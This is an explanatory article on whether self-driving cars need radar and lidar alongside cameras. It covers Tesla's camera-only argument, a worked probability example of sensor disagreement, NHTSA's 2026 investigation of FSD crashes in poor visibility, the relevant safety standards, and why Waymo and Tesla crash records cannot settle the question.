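After the Williston crash in 2016, Tesla gave radar a larger role in triggering the brakes. In 2021 it began to remove the radar, and in 2022 it dropped its short-range ultrasonic sensors too. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had opposed lidar for longer. In 2019, according to Fortune (2025), he called it "a fool's errand" and described the sensors as expensive and unnecessary. Dolgov replies that each of Waymo's six generations of hardware has drastically cut the price, so an objection based on today's prices will not last.

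Musk's argument about reliability is more interesting. In August 2025 he wrote on X, the social network he owns, that lidar and radar make a car less safe because they sometimes disagree with the cameras, and the car then faces the question of which to believe. Finviz also reports his claim that turning off the radar in Teslas made them safer. In its strongest form, the case runs like this:

1. A self-driving car needs excellent vision whatever else it carries, because only cameras can read signs and the colours of traffic lights.
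2. Cameras already record enough information to drive, so the remaining problem is one of AI, not of sensors.
3. When a second sensor contradicts the cameras, it helps only if the car can tell that the second sensor is right.
4. If that sensor is much less accurate than the cameras, following it mostly adds errors, while ignoring it makes it useless.
5. Calibrating, synchronising and training with the extra sensor takes effort that could improve the vision system.

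The conclusion is that a car with good cameras is safer without the radar. Dolgov accepts part of the last premise. CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026) quotes him as saying that more sensors improve performance but add complexity. Experiments also support that premise, since a severe timing fault made SB-BEVFusion perform much worse with both sensors than with lidar alone.

A calculation shows when the fourth premise is right. Suppose that in clear daylight a very good camera detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and has a ghost rate of one in 10,000. The radar misses 5% and has a ghost rate of 1%, and its errors are independent of the camera's. If either sensor alone could trigger the brakes, the car's ghost rate would be about a hundred times the camera's. Chair and Varshney's weighted rule avoids this. With an initial probability of 10%, a pedestrian reported only by the camera is 98%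 likely to be real, and one reported only by the radar is 0.1% likely. The rule therefore follows the camera whenever the two disagree, so the camera's yes-or-no answer would lead to the same decisions without any radar.

But if dense fog causes the camera to miss 60% of pedestrians and the other rates stay the same, a pedestrian reported only by the radar is 86% likely to be real. Which sensor to trust therefore depends on the conditions, so the car has to be able to identify them. Even in daylight, radar could help with the few people for whom the camera's evidence is ambiguous, if both sensors supplied confidence scores.

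A camera-only car must also detect conditions that degrade its cameras. When the camera detects no pedestrian, the probability that one is present is about 0.001% in clear air but about 6% in the fog. Without a second sensor to resolve the doubt, the car can only slow down, stop or prompt the driver to take over, and it can't do any of these in time if it fails to detect the degradation.

### The US visibility investigation

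US regulators are investigating this kind of failure in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 into crashes in glare, airborne dust and similar conditions, and upgraded it on 18 March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of which killed a person in November 2023.

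When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view was degraded. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions. NHTSA notes that in these crashes FSD had either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

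Tesla began developing an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted a report on the fatal crash. By the company's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. NHTSA suspects that the crash count is too low, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for crashes with FSD engaged.

The agency asked for much more in July. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) seeks all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system. The letter does not disclose what the document contains, so its title is not evidence that radar would have prevented the crashes. Other questions bear directly on the trade-off between misses and ghosts:

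- Why did a 2024 update change the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove its chime?
- How did Tesla reduce false braking in poor visibility, and did it miss more real hazards as a result?
- How well does "direct photon counting", a way of processing camera data that Tesla promoted in 2025, deal with glare?

According to Chakraborty (2026), in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, the agency has to complete this stage, called an engineering analysis, before it can seek a recall. In its July letter, the agency asked Tesla to say by 12 August whether it intends to file a recall for any of its changes. The letter did not announce a recall.

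The alleged defect is the failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver, not the lack of radar. The crashes are still evidence against Tesla's implementation of the camera-only design, because a car with one kind of sensor depends heavily on detecting when that sensor is unreliable. They don't show how many crashes radar would have prevented, because that would require crash rates for similar cars with radar in the same conditions. The Tesla that hit the trailer at Williston crashed despite having radar.

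### What safety standards ask for

Three standards shape how engineers argue that such designs are safe, and none of them names a winning set of sensors.

ISO 26262 deals with faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. It assigns each safety requirement a level from A to D, with D the strictest, according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. A manufacturer may split a level D requirement between two channels that each meet the less demanding process for level B, but only if the channels are sufficiently independent. Engineers have to look for common causes of failure, such as a shared power supply, and for ways a fault in one channel could spread to the other. Mobileye's two channels are natural candidates for this split, but Waymo's camera and lidar encoders are not, because all their outputs pass through the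 same later layers.

A sensor can also cause harm without being faulty. A working camera may not pick out a dark coat at dusk, and a detector trained on data without wheelchair users may miss one. ISO 21448 covers these hazards, which it calls functional insufficiencies, along with foreseeable misuse. Under the standard, developers are expected to identify the conditions that trigger them and search for unknown dangerous scenarios. The Tesla crashes seem to fall into this category, since glare and dust can obscure the view of a camera that is working as designed.

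Redundancy helps against functional insufficiencies only if the channels don't share them. *The Safety Shell* simulated several designs with an insufficiency in either one channel or two. When it affected the road models in both channels, collisions increased in three of the designs. A third channel, though limited in function, helped the car stay in operation.

Under UL 4600, a developer writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a particular use. The standard does not prescribe a design. Mobileye would have to defend its claim that the channels fail independently, and Waymo its claim that testing reveals what a joint network misses. Tesla would need to show that its cars detect when their cameras can't see. Each company has to state such assumptions in its safety case, though they may still be wrong.

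Government rules also tend to specify performance instead of sensors. UN Regulation No. 157 has since 2021 covered cars that keep their lane while the driver looks away. It originally required a forward detection range of at least 46 metres and let the manufacturer choose how to achieve it.

US federal rules did not stop Tesla from launching a camera-only vehicle in 2026. The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, and Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* reports that it has eight cameras and no lidar or radar. Tesla put it into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September, after certifying that it met all applicable federal safety standards. NHTSA opened an audit of that certification the same day (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The agency is examining how Tesla reached its conclusion and whether it was right to treat some standards as inapplicable to the car. The notice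 mentions no requirement for a particular sensor or for redundant sensors.

### Why crash records cannot settle the argument

Waymo has a far longer driverless record than Tesla. Electrek reports that in 220 million miles with no one at the wheel, Waymo's cars had 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Tesla had reported 380,000 driverless miles. Electrek estimates that Tesla's robotaxis with a safety monitor on board crashed about three times as often as human drivers.

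These figures are much better evidence about the two services than about fusion. Waymo's result reflects its whole system, including detailed maps, the validation layer and the company's decisions about where and when to drive. The maps alone could matter a lot, since Waymo treats them as another input and finds them especially useful in poor visibility. Tesla's driverless miles came from small areas of Texas at low speeds, while Waymo served 15 US cities. A monitor can prevent some crashes the software would have caused, and may report minor ones that another company's records leave out. FSD crashes also depend on how attentive the driver was.

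Tesla's cars have driven too few driverless miles for a comparison of serious crash rates. Even if all 380,000 miles had been free of serious crashes, that would show with 95% confidence only that such crashes happen less than once every 127,000 miles or so. Human drivers typically go millions of miles between serious-injury crashes.

Waymo's record, however, counts against Mobileye's premise that a system with intermediate fusion needs hundreds of millions of hours of driving. At an average of 25 miles per hour, Waymo's 220 million miles amount to nearly nine million hours, which was enough to compare its system with human drivers on serious injuries. Mobileye can answer that Waymo changed its software many times during those miles, so the total does not validate any single version, and that nine million hours are far too few to demonstrate a thousandfold reduction in deaths.

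A direct test would keep the cars, roads, maps and planning software the same and change only the fusion. A company could run a joint network and a pair of separate channels on the same recordings, then count each design's dangerous errors, both missed objects and detections of objects that aren't there. This would work for errors that occur every few thousand hours, but not for the rarest ones. Tesla may already have useful data on the narrower question of whether radar helps. NHTSA has asked the company for any tests in poor visibility from before and after it removed radar in 2021, and for comparisons between versions of the system. The results would need careful interpretation, because Tesla also replaced much of the software at that time.
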